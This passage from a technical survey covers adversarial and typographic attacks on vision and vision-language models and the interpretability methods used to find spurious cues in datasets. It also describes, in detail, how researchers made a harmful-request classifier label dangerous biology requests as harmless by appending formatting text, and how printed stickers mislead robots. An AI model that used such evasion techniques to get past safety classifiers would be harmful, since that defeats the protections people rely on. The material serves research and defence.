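In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) retested written-word attacks on newer models. They collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They then made a second version of each photograph with the word covered in the colour of the note. Both versions contain the note, so a difference in accuracy between them must come from the word.

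For each photograph, a model had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 models that match images with text, as CLIP does, the word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The researchers also tested chat models that accept images. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
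| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so this version of CLIP chose the written word more often than the object. The LLaVA models use the same CLIP image network, but the one with the largest language model resisted the attack much better than the smaller ones. The attack also affected the stronger commercial models, raising Claude Sonnet 4's error rate from 0.7% to 8.9% and GPT-4o's from 0.5% to 3.2%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

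Training data also made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one image network trained on different data, and accuracy when the word was visible ranged from 68% to 92%.

The weakness matters more when a model controls a machine. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) attacks household robots that pick up objects, using physical stickers with printed words. It also describes SceneTAP, in which a language model chooses misleading text and places it where it looks natural to people. SceneTAP misled leading models even in physical scenes. Work on defences includes *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) and *Dyslexify*, which protects CLIP by switching off the attention heads that carry information about text.

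### Patches that suggest an object

Activation atlases and neuron formulas describe what favours a class in general, but an attacker usually wants to know what would turn one particular class into another. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) started with attacks of that kind and used them to look for an explanation of the network's behaviour.

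They attacked ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. They created each patch by adjusting the internal activations of an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, rather than optimising the patch's pixels directly. They did this until the classifier mistook photographs of one class for another wherever they placed the patch. Because the generator had learned to draw objects, its patches tended to contain things a person could describe. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies, for example, contained coloured circles.

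A patch like this might work because of its coloured circles, or because the generator hid a pattern in the pixels that nobody would notice. To test these explanations, the researchers chose a natural object that also has coloured circles, a traffic light. They pasted one into a photograph of a bee that the classifier had labelled correctly with 55% confidence. The classifier then labelled the image "fly" with 97% confidence. An ordinary photograph of a traffic light shouldn't contain a pattern optimised against this network, so the result supports the explanation based on coloured circles.

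The researchers made four attacks of this kind. They tried no more than ten natural pictures for each, except for the attack that made the network mistake traffic lights for flies, which they do not claim is necessarily adversarial. For each attack, they displayed the 6 photographs out of 50 on which the pasted object had raised the target class's score most. The published examples therefore show that the mistakes happen, but not how often.

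As a clearer comparison for the optimised patches, the researchers pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class, and the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also printed the ten best of 100 optimised patches and photographed each one beside nine objects. The average confidence in the target class was 0.312 for these photographs. Much of the effect therefore survived printing and photography.

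They compared their method with one inspired by activation atlases, using a harder pair of classes, Indian and African elephants. Visualising the features of each class didn't reveal anything useful to paste, probably because the two classes share so many features. Patches trained to make the network classify photographs of one species as the other were more helpful.

### SNAFUE, an automatic search

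People still had to study the patches, guess which object they resembled and try it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). They ran it on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For a chosen pair of classes, such as "envelope" and "carton", it works as follows:

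1. Train 30 patches with an image generator to turn envelopes into cartons, and keep the 10 that work best.
2. Run these patches and roughly a quarter of a million natural images through the classifier, and record the activations in the layer just before its output.
3. Give less weight to neurons whose activations vary widely among the 10 patches, and more weight to the patches that fool the classifier best.
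4. Select the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of a patch. Leave out any image for which "carton" is among the classifier's ten most likely answers.
5. Paste each of the 300 at random places in 50 photographs of envelopes, and keep the 10 that most increase the classifier's confidence in "carton".

For envelopes and cartons, SNAFUE returned pictures of cats. A person only needs to look at the final ten images and describe what they have in common. The researchers also tried to automate this step, using one model to caption the images and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. This worked for cats and for children, but mostly failed when the common property was a colour or a pattern.

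SNAFUE reproduced all nine successful copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of, including three from the activation atlases. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each of the 1,000 classes with the five that the network most often confused it with. An image's success rate is the share of photographs that the classifier assigns to the target class with the image pasted in, minus the share without it. Of the 50,000 selected images, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best image reached that level for 963 of the 5,000 pairs.

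For comparison, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4% reached the 50% level. These patches are a baseline and don't reveal a weakness, because a piece of a carton is real evidence of a carton. SNAFUE's images reached the same level about two-thirds as often, even though the method tries to exclude images that resemble the target.

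A more direct control would screen 300 randomly chosen natural images in the same way. Some of SNAFUE's success probably comes from the screening, because the results improved as the researchers tried more natural images, while training more generated patches made little difference. The reported rates may also be a little high, since the researchers apparently chose the best images using the same 50 photographs per class that they used to report results.

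The method did much worse on unrelated classes. The researchers tested 100 pairings of clothing with traffic objects, because a car's vision system has to recognise pedestrians, who wear clothes. Only 1 of 1,000 selected images fooled the classifier at least half the time, but for 87 of the pairs, at least one selected image fooled it on at least one photograph.

The researchers think some of the images succeeded because of the dataset and others because of the network. Pictures of young children made the network label bicycles built for two as "tricycles", which the researchers attribute to bias in the training photographs. The network also treated red and orange cars like fiddler crabs, and black and white birds like killer whales. The researchers attribute these mistakes to how it represents images. They inferred both causes from the pictures and did not check the training set.

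SNAFUE can also return images that explain little. When searching for images that would make the network label hippopotamuses as "Indian elephants", it selected African elephants, which the filter for the target class had missed. For one pair of dog breeds, many of the selected images contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and nobody could tell from looking which of these features mattered.

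### Pictures made from neuron descriptions

The earlier attacks on CLIP relied on people to notice what a neuron responded to. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) generated descriptions of neurons automatically and used them to produce pictures that fool the model.

Switching off a single neuron in CLIP reveals little, because other neurons compensate for it. The researchers instead calculated how much a neuron contributes to the final output through the attention heads in later layers. They call this its second-order effect. For a given neuron it is large for fewer than 2% of images, and it pushes the output in roughly the same direction each time. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so they could approximate that direction, r, as a weighted sum of the directions for a few words:

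r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γₘtₘ

Here tⱼ is the direction for word j and γⱼ is its weight. One neuron's words included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet". A neuron that responds to both boats and cars is a possible weakness, because a picture of one might activate it and count as evidence for the other.

To find words that might cause a particular mistake, the researchers took the 100 neurons that best separated the two class names. They multiplied each word's weight in a neuron's description by the neuron's effect on the choice between the classes, then added the products across neurons to get the word's score. For example, if a neuron has an effect of 0.5 towards "automobile" and its description gives "yacht" a weight of 0.4, the neuron adds 0.2 to the score for "yacht".

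A language model then wrote scene descriptions that combined high-scoring words with the true class, and an image generator made pictures from them. The researchers removed pictures that contained the wrong class or lacked the true one. For comparison, they also chose words in three other ways: from 100 random neurons, from a standard measure of each neuron's total effect, and from the words closest in CLIP to the difference between the two class names. The last method needs no neuron descriptions. The table gives the number of pictures per 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs.

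| True class and wrong answer | Second-order effects | Closest words | Total effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, "deer" | 22.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird, "frog" | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship, "automobile" | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship, "truck" | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse, "automobile" | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The neuron descriptions did best on all five tasks. Their lead on dogs and deer is far larger than the variation between runs, but their lead on birds and frogs is not. Attribution maps also indicated that the added objects contributed most to the wrong answers. Most pictures still failed to fool CLIP, even though it had only two classes to choose from. A better understanding of the model should let an attacker cause more mistakes, so Gandelsman and colleagues suggest judging interpretability methods by how often such attacks succeed, and their table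 is an early example.

### Attacks on text classifiers

Mu and Andreas also applied their formulas to a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this model, the formulas could use only words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences.

One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". In one pair, the first sentence describes women preparing a meal, and the second correctly says that the ladies are cooking. The researchers changed the second sentence to say that nobody but the ladies is cooking. The first sentence neither confirms nor rules this out, but the model answered "contradiction". Adding a couch to another scene caused the same mistake through a different neuron.

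The better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the model was on sentence pairs that activated the neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the concepts available to the formulas. A rule about single words is too simple for comparing sentences, so a neuron that closely follows such a rule is probably relying on a spurious cue.

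This weakness came from the dataset and could be found without a neural network. Earlier researchers had measured which words in the same training data were most strongly associated with each label, and the top two for "contradiction" were "nobody" and "sleeping". Mu and Andreas then found that the model had learned this association, and they used it in an attack.

The clearest case of an explanation that leads to both an attack and a dataset fault comes from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 paper by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful requests about biology, some using a language model's raw activations and others using the features of a sparse autoencoder. The training requests were largely synthetic.

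The researchers looked at the features with the largest weights and the requests that activated them. One feature counted strongly towards "harmless" but responded to instructions about academic formatting, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. In three synthetic datasets, this feature was active in 10% to 15% of requests, and a large majority of those requests were harmless. The formatting was a spurious cue introduced during data generation.

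They also removed the feature and retrained the classifier. Its performance fell on several of the synthetic datasets but did not change on the "human" dataset. The feature had therefore raised scores on test sets with the same fault, but had not helped on the more important "human" dataset.

To build the attack, they wrote three endings that activated the feature and added each one to 300 harmful requests, which made 900 test inputs. The classifiers had rated the original requests as very likely to be harmful, but they rated almost all of the altered ones as harmless, even though the requests were just as dangerous as before.

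For comparison, the researchers also looked for cues in the raw activations. They took the activations with the largest weights, looked at the examples that triggered them most, and again wrote three endings. These had far less effect, and the great majority of the requests were still classified as "harmful". The endings based on the SAE feature fooled both kinds of classifier, including the one that never used an SAE, as one would expect if the fault was in their shared training data.

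The comparison favours SAE features over raw activations for finding cues, but it rests on one feature and six endings. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary results from a lab meeting. All 300 requests came from the training set, and nobody tested whether a simple count of common phrases would have found the same cue. The researchers point out that word counts miss more abstract properties, but formatting instructions use fairly recognisable vocabulary, so a count might have worked here. They also consider raw activations a strong baseline for classification itself, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most.

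### Prediction and plain search

A successful prediction is strong evidence for an explanation, because few people would have a reason to expect that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the network classify it as a shark.

A successful attack is more direct evidence of the input's effect than of what happens inside the network. The baseball attack shows that baseballs raise the score for sharks. This is consistent with a shared detector for stitching and teeth, but baseballs could also raise the score in another way. A further test would be to switch off the supposed detector and see whether the attack stops working. Mu and Andreas likewise warn that explanations of single neurons do not establish a complete causal chain from input to decision.

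Selection is a bigger problem. Researchers usually publish the predictions that worked, often on the photographs where they worked best, and seldom say how many they tried. Suppose one in twenty natural pictures would make the network label most bees as flies. Someone who knows nothing about the network and tries ten pictures has a 40% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 300 pictures, success is almost certain. A single striking example is therefore weak evidence that reading the network helped, even if it is good evidence that the weakness exists.

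Comparison with a search that had the same number of attempts but no access to the network's internal parts would settle this. The search through class names on CLIP came close to that comparison, and it found more attacks than using the neurons did. Gandelsman and colleagues' closest-words method provides another partial comparison, in which the neuron descriptions usually worked better. For an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, ordinary pixel attacks are often easier. *Pixels still beat text* tried both handwritten stickers and small pixel changes against CLIP on CIFAR-10 photographs, and found it very easy to change one class to another by following the gradient.

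Cues such as noodles or academic formatting are more useful to a developer, who can count them in the training data. A search over natural pictures or phrases can also find these cues, so reading the network is only worthwhile if it takes fewer attempts or finds cues the search would miss. Researchers can test this better when they know which weaknesses exist, so some use networks with planted backdoors.

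## Image datasets examined through the models trained on them

An attribution map explains a model's answer for one image, but a fault in a dataset usually affects many. Researchers have therefore computed maps for whole classes and looked for patterns among them. In several well-known datasets, they found faults that nobody had been looking for.

### The tag in the horse photographs

The horse classifier in the worked example has a real counterpart. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network first trained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edges and textures in each region of a photograph as a list of numbers and then takes a weighted sum.

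They made the attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the classifier's score and passes it back layer by layer. At each step, the method divides a neuron's share of the score among the neuron's inputs:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (z₁ⱼ + z₂ⱼ + …)

Here Rⱼ is the share of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount input i contributed to its activation. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the classifier's output. For a single weighted sum without a constant, LRP gives the same result as gradient times input.

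On photographs of horses, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the photographs had a copyright tag naming their source. When the researchers edited the tag out of one photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These edits to individual photographs show that the tag can determine the classifier's answer, but they don't measure how often it does.

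The test score did not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags. The table gives both classifiers' average precision for the dataset's six kinds of four-legged or winged animal. Average precision reaches 100 when a classifier ranks every photograph containing the animal above every photograph without it.

| Animal | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
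| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |

The two classifiers look equally good on horses. The Fisher vector classifier did 20 points better on horses than on any other animal in the table, which hints at a problem, but horses might simply have been easier to recognise. Nothing in the scores points to a tag, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, according to Lapuschkin and colleagues.

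The tag cannot explain the whole score, because most of the horse photographs don't have one. Many show riding competitions, and the classifier also relied on hurdles. It recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the classifiers learned the tag. The Fisher vector method computes a separate list of numbers for each of eight regions, including the four quarters of the image, so a tag that is always in the same corner always affects the same few numbers. The network had also been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and other horses, and could use what it had learned from them.

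### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Finding the tag this way required someone to look through individual maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated much of the search with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape, which makes them quicker to compare.
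3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point with links to the maps most like it.
4. Divide the graph into clusters that have many links inside them and few between them.
5. Look at the images in the clusters that stand apart, and decide whether the highlighted parts have anything to do with the class.

The fourth step uses a standard technique called spectral clustering. Let A be a table of the link strengths between maps, and D a diagonal table of each map's total link strength. The program computes the eigenvalues of

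L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. For example, take four maps, with a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second map to the third, they become 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups.

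SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse images. One showed a horse and rider, one showed hurdles and other parts of the riding scene, and two showed the tag. The tag probably produced two clusters because one contained upright photographs and the other wide ones, so the tag's position and shape differed between them after resizing.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. The eigengaps for "aeroplane" were unusually large, and one cluster of maps highlighted the edges of the images. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually made plain blue bands, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Nobody could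 have found this fault by checking the original photographs, because it arose when the researchers prepared them for training.

### Artefacts in ImageNet and skin photographs

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, few enough for a person to compare their eigenvalues. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) adapted SpRAy to ImageNet's 1,000 classes by giving each class a separability score, which is high when the class's clusters are far apart compared with the spread inside them.

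The class "laptop" stood out for a large cluster of near-copies of one image, a computer-drawn laptop lid with different patterns printed on it. Other clusters contained a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across photographs of cartons, and a grey border around mountain bikes. In the class "stole", a kind of shawl, one cluster contained mannequins, and the maps highlighted their heads.

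To check the ranking, the researchers inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 chosen at random, judging for themselves what counted as a suspicious cue. Among the top 20, a higher score strongly indicated such a cue. In the other two groups, the score barely indicated which classes had one, and a very low score did not guarantee that a class had none.

A distinct cluster can also be harmless. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that stood out most contained good photographs of swimming trunks. The suspicious cluster, which showed men's bare upper bodies, ranked third out of 32.

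A highlighted cue does not always have much effect. The researchers added some of the artefacts to every image in a validation set of 100 classes. Accuracy collapsed when they added the cutting pattern from images of jigsaw puzzles, although a pattern that large may also hide part of the picture. The garbage truck watermark made only a slight difference. This surprised the researchers because the maps had highlighted it clearly, and without the test it would have looked as serious as any other fault.

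They also tried a simpler method, designed to catch backdoors, that needs no attribution maps. It flags images whose activations are unusual for their labelled class. In one version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, they put a small grey patch on 10% of the images and labelled all of those "airplane". The method identified the altered images perfectly, because a car, for example, is unusual in the "airplane" class. In another version, they put the patch on a quarter of the real aeroplanes and left the labels alone. The method then did barely better than chance, because an aeroplane with a patch is still much like the others. The experiment shows that the simpler method can miss a spurious cue, but it doesn't show how much better SpRAy would have done, because they tested SpRAy on coloured digits instead of these images.

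Medical images have similar faults with more serious consequences. ISIC 2019 is a collection of skin photographs for training models to recognise cancer and other conditions. Brightly coloured sticking plasters appear in some photographs of ordinary moles, the largest class, but not in any other class. A model that associates plasters with moles could classify a cancer as a harmless mole because there is a plaster next to it. Anders and colleagues treated this cue as already known rather than finding it with SpRAy. They used attribution maps to examine its effect on a network that was 82.15% accurate.

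Researchers fitted a linear probe to separate mole photographs with plasters from those without, then added the probe's direction to the network's activations for every image. The average probability of "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and that of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. Maps of the probe's response confirmed that it was responding mainly to the plasters. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers changed the activations instead of adding plasters to photographs of cancers. They also developed ways to remove such cues from a trained model.

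### A search through every ImageNet class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, screened all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that alone can make a model predict the class. They call these cues harmful to distinguish them from useful context. A person who sees a bird feeder may reasonably expect a hummingbird, but would not report one when the feeder is empty.

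Their method starts from the last layer before the output, where multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight gives its contribution to a class. Across the training photographs of that class, a standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the combinations of contributions that vary most. The class score splits exactly into these parts:

score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …

Bird feeders are fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs, so the neurons that respond to them are active together in some photographs and inactive in the rest. One α rises when a feeder is present.

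For each class, the program took the 128 combinations that varied most and optimised an artificial image to maximise each one, starting from plain grey. It kept the ten combinations whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. For each of the ten, a person looked at the artificial image, the five training photographs with the highest α and their attribution maps, and marked the combination as spurious if the images consistently showed something other than the class. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.

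The network was trained adversarially, because artificial images from an ordinary network would look like noise. To test whether other networks shared its faults, Neuhaus and colleagues searched a separate collection of 9 million photographs for ones that showed the cue but not the class. They found pictures of bird feeders that all four of their classifiers labelled "hummingbird", graffiti labelled "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves labelled "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the classifiers still labelled these pictures "hummingbird", even though ImageNet has a class for bees. Three of the four classifiers had ordinary training, which suggests that the cues came from the training photographs.

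Real photographs are better evidence here than edited ones, because pasting or blanking out part of a picture can introduce artefacts. The ordinary test set had not revealed the problem because every photograph labelled "hummingbird" contains a hummingbird, and hardly any photographs under other labels contain an empty feeder. The problem is easier to notice when two classes share a cue. Jets of water are more common in photographs of fireboats than of fountains, so the classifiers labelled many fountains "fireboat", and those mistakes lower the test score.

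Neuhaus and colleagues took 100 of the cues and, for each one, collected 75 photographs that showed the cue but not the class. They then measured how often a classifier assigned a higher probability of the class to a real example than to one of these photographs. A score of 1 would mean that every real example received a higher probability than every photograph showing only the cue.

| Classifier | Training data | Average score |
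|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet (21,000 classes), then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-L, based on CLIP | 2 billion captioned images, then ImageNet | 0.912 |

The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, which may be why it helped. All of the classifiers had the problem to some degree, but the photographs were a hard test because the researchers had kept only those that at least two of their four classifiers got wrong. The scores therefore don't measure how often an ordinary picture of a bird feeder would cause a mistake.

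An earlier search of single neurons, which used looser criteria, reported 630 spurious cues in 357 classes but missed the bird feeder. The five neurons that contributed most to "hummingbird" responded to much the same photographs, whereas the combinations of neurons that Neuhaus and colleagues used separate different kinds of photograph.

### Models without labels and scientific measurements

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used techniques based on LRP to examine unsupervised models, which learn patterns from unlabelled data. It found widespread Clever Hans effects, in which a model is right for the wrong reasons. Developers build many other systems on top of unsupervised models, so a fault in one model can spread to all the systems built on it.

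Without class labels, researchers can't check whether a cue correlates with a class, so they need another way to decide that a model has used the wrong evidence. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn what normal images look like and flag anything unusual. It compared each attribution map with the pixels that people had marked as the defect. Every model flagged some images because of the wrong pixels, but the models went wrong in different ways, and combining them reduced the problem. This comparison depends on the maps being accurate.

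Recent work on materials has found a similar problem in measurements that few people could check by eye. X-rays passing through a crystal produce peaks, called Bragg reflections, whose pattern depends on how the crystal's atoms are arranged. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, Redad Mehdi and collaborators at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy. Both networks had already been trained on ImageNet photographs, and one had also been trained on simulated diffraction patterns, before the researchers trained both on 250 real measurements. Their paper appeared in *Communications Materials* in October 2026.

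Both networks were accurate in ordinary tests. But attention maps and tests with altered inputs indicated that the network trained without simulated data relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections. Noise can predict an alloy's composition only if it differs systematically between samples, perhaps because the laboratory measured them under different conditions. That would be a fault in the data, but comparing two networks cannot establish it. The result also qualifies the earlier finding about horses. Training on ImageNet helped a network ignore the copyright tag, probably because ImageNet contains similar animals, but ImageNet contains nothing like a diffraction pattern.

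The tests with altered inputs are probably the stronger evidence here. Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) warn in *SPEAR* that ordinary attention maps of diffraction data tend to follow the tallest peaks, whether or not those peaks matter, and can shift unpredictably between similar samples.

A map that highlights empty space does not prove a fault either. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that distinguishes lithium nickel oxide from nickel oxide by their electron diffraction patterns. For some predictions, its maps avoided the bright spots and highlighted seemingly empty areas beside them. If the other material would produce a spot there, the missing spot is good evidence, but recognizing this requires knowledge of the physics.

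### Screening recorded attributes before training

All these searches need a trained model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the dataset first. Its method, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It examines attributes recorded with each image, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, to find which ones a model could exploit as a shortcut.

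An attribute has to meet two conditions to be a risk. Its utility measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In the example with 100 horses and 100 cars, H(Y) is 1 bit. If 96 of the horse photographs and none of the car photographs have a tag, the tag's utility is 0.88 bits. If only 20 of the horse photographs have the tag, as in PASCAL VOC, its utility falls to 0.11 bits, so even a small utility can matter. G-AUDIT also adjusts utility for agreement that would arise by chance.

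Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image alone. Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network to guess the attribute, then calculate how much its guesses reduce uncertainty about the true value. The guess for each image comes from a network that was not trained on it. Where the label affects the image's appearance, as a disease does, they train one network per label. Otherwise a network might seem to detect a patient's age when it was recognising a disease common in older people.

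They applied G-AUDIT to the same ISIC 2019 skin photographs, with the conditions grouped into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

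The greatest risks came from the year and the image's original dimensions, which have nothing to do with the patient. They probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The researchers had resized every image before the test, but the networks could still infer the original dimensions from remaining traces.

To estimate how much such a shortcut could hurt a classifier, they added an obvious artificial marker to the images and varied its utility. They trained a classifier on these images and tested it on others in which the marker always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the marker had about the same utility as the real attributes, the AUC (the chance that the classifier ranks a malignant image above a benign one) fell by about 0.2. This test measures a worst case and does not show that any existing classifier uses image height.

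The two quantities also help interpret linear probes. A probe trained on the activations of a skin classifier could recover the patient's sex fairly well, but sex had a utility of only 0.003, so using it would have helped the classifier little. An earlier method for medical images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used the same two quantities and reliably identified artefacts that were nearly invisible to people.

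### What the two approaches miss

SpRAy depends on differences between images of the same class. If every horse photograph had the same tag in the same corner, their maps would all highlight it and no separate cluster would appear. The method of Neuhaus and colleagues has a similar limit because it detects what varies within a class. The tag would be the easiest case for G-AUDIT, with the highest possible utility, provided somebody had recorded it.

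SpRAy can also miss a cue that only some of the images have. For each of the ten handwritten digits in turn, Anders and colleagues coloured a fifth of that digit's examples and trained a new network. SpRAy detected most of the colours that the networks had learned to use. It missed the colour for the digit 8, although the network often mistook other digits for an 8 when they had that colour.

A person must then recognise what the images in a cluster have in common and judge whether it is relevant. This is easy for a watermark but would be much harder for traces of an image's original size, which may be spread across the whole picture, with no distinct region for a map to highlight.

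G-AUDIT can detect such traces, but only for attributes in the records. Drenkow and colleagues did not include sticking plasters among the attributes they tested, so the audit could have picked up that cue only indirectly, for example if some clinics used plasters more than others. Few datasets record grey borders or mannequin heads. G-AUDIT also needs human judgement, because a legitimate sign of disease has high utility and detectability too. Age affects the risk of skin cancer, so a doctor may want the model to use it.

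SpRAy also differs from G-AUDIT in that it describes one model, and another model trained on the same photographs may have different faults. If Lapuschkin and colleagues had examined only the deep network, they would not have found the copyright tag. G-AUDIT identifies cues in a dataset that any model could exploit, but not which of them a particular model uses. A developer could use SpRAy to discover a cue, record which images contain it, and then use G-AUDIT to measure its utility across the dataset.

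Neither approach is suited to finding scattered label errors. A few mislabelled photographs with nothing else in common don't form a cluster or share a recorded attribute, so researchers look for them one at a time, often with influence scores.

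## Tracing errors back to single training examples

The direct way to measure how much one training example affects a model is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two models' loss on a given input. Doing this for every image in a dataset of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the effects from a single run.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method that statisticians had used on small linear models since the 1970s. It scores the effect of a training example z on the loss for another input z′:

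I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L(z) is its gradient for example z with respect to the model's weights rather than the input's pixels. This gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products.

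Read from right to left, the formula shows the effect of counting z slightly more in training. The weights shift in the direction that lowers the loss on z, −∇L(z). H⁻¹ shrinks the shift in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by ∇L(z′) gives the change in the loss on z′, so a positive score means that z raises that loss. Removing z from a set of n examples changes the loss on z′ by about −I/n.

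Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace the errors of a model that predicted which of 20,000 diabetic patients would soon return to hospital, based on 127 recorded attributes. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 other attributes had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. All four labels were correct, so the errors came from which children the dataset included.

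A network with a million weights has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang approximate the product H⁻¹∇L(z′) without computing the full matrix.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that doesn't need the Hessian. TracIn estimates the influence of a training example z on another example z′ by adding up how much the loss on z′ changed each time the model trained on z. In each of these steps, every weight changes by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For a small step, the loss on z′ falls by about η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training on z therefore lowers the loss on z′ when the two gradients point in similar directions.

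Nobody wants to store every step of a long training run, but developers often save checkpoints, copies of the weights at regular intervals. TracIn therefore computes the product at each checkpoint and adds the results:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)

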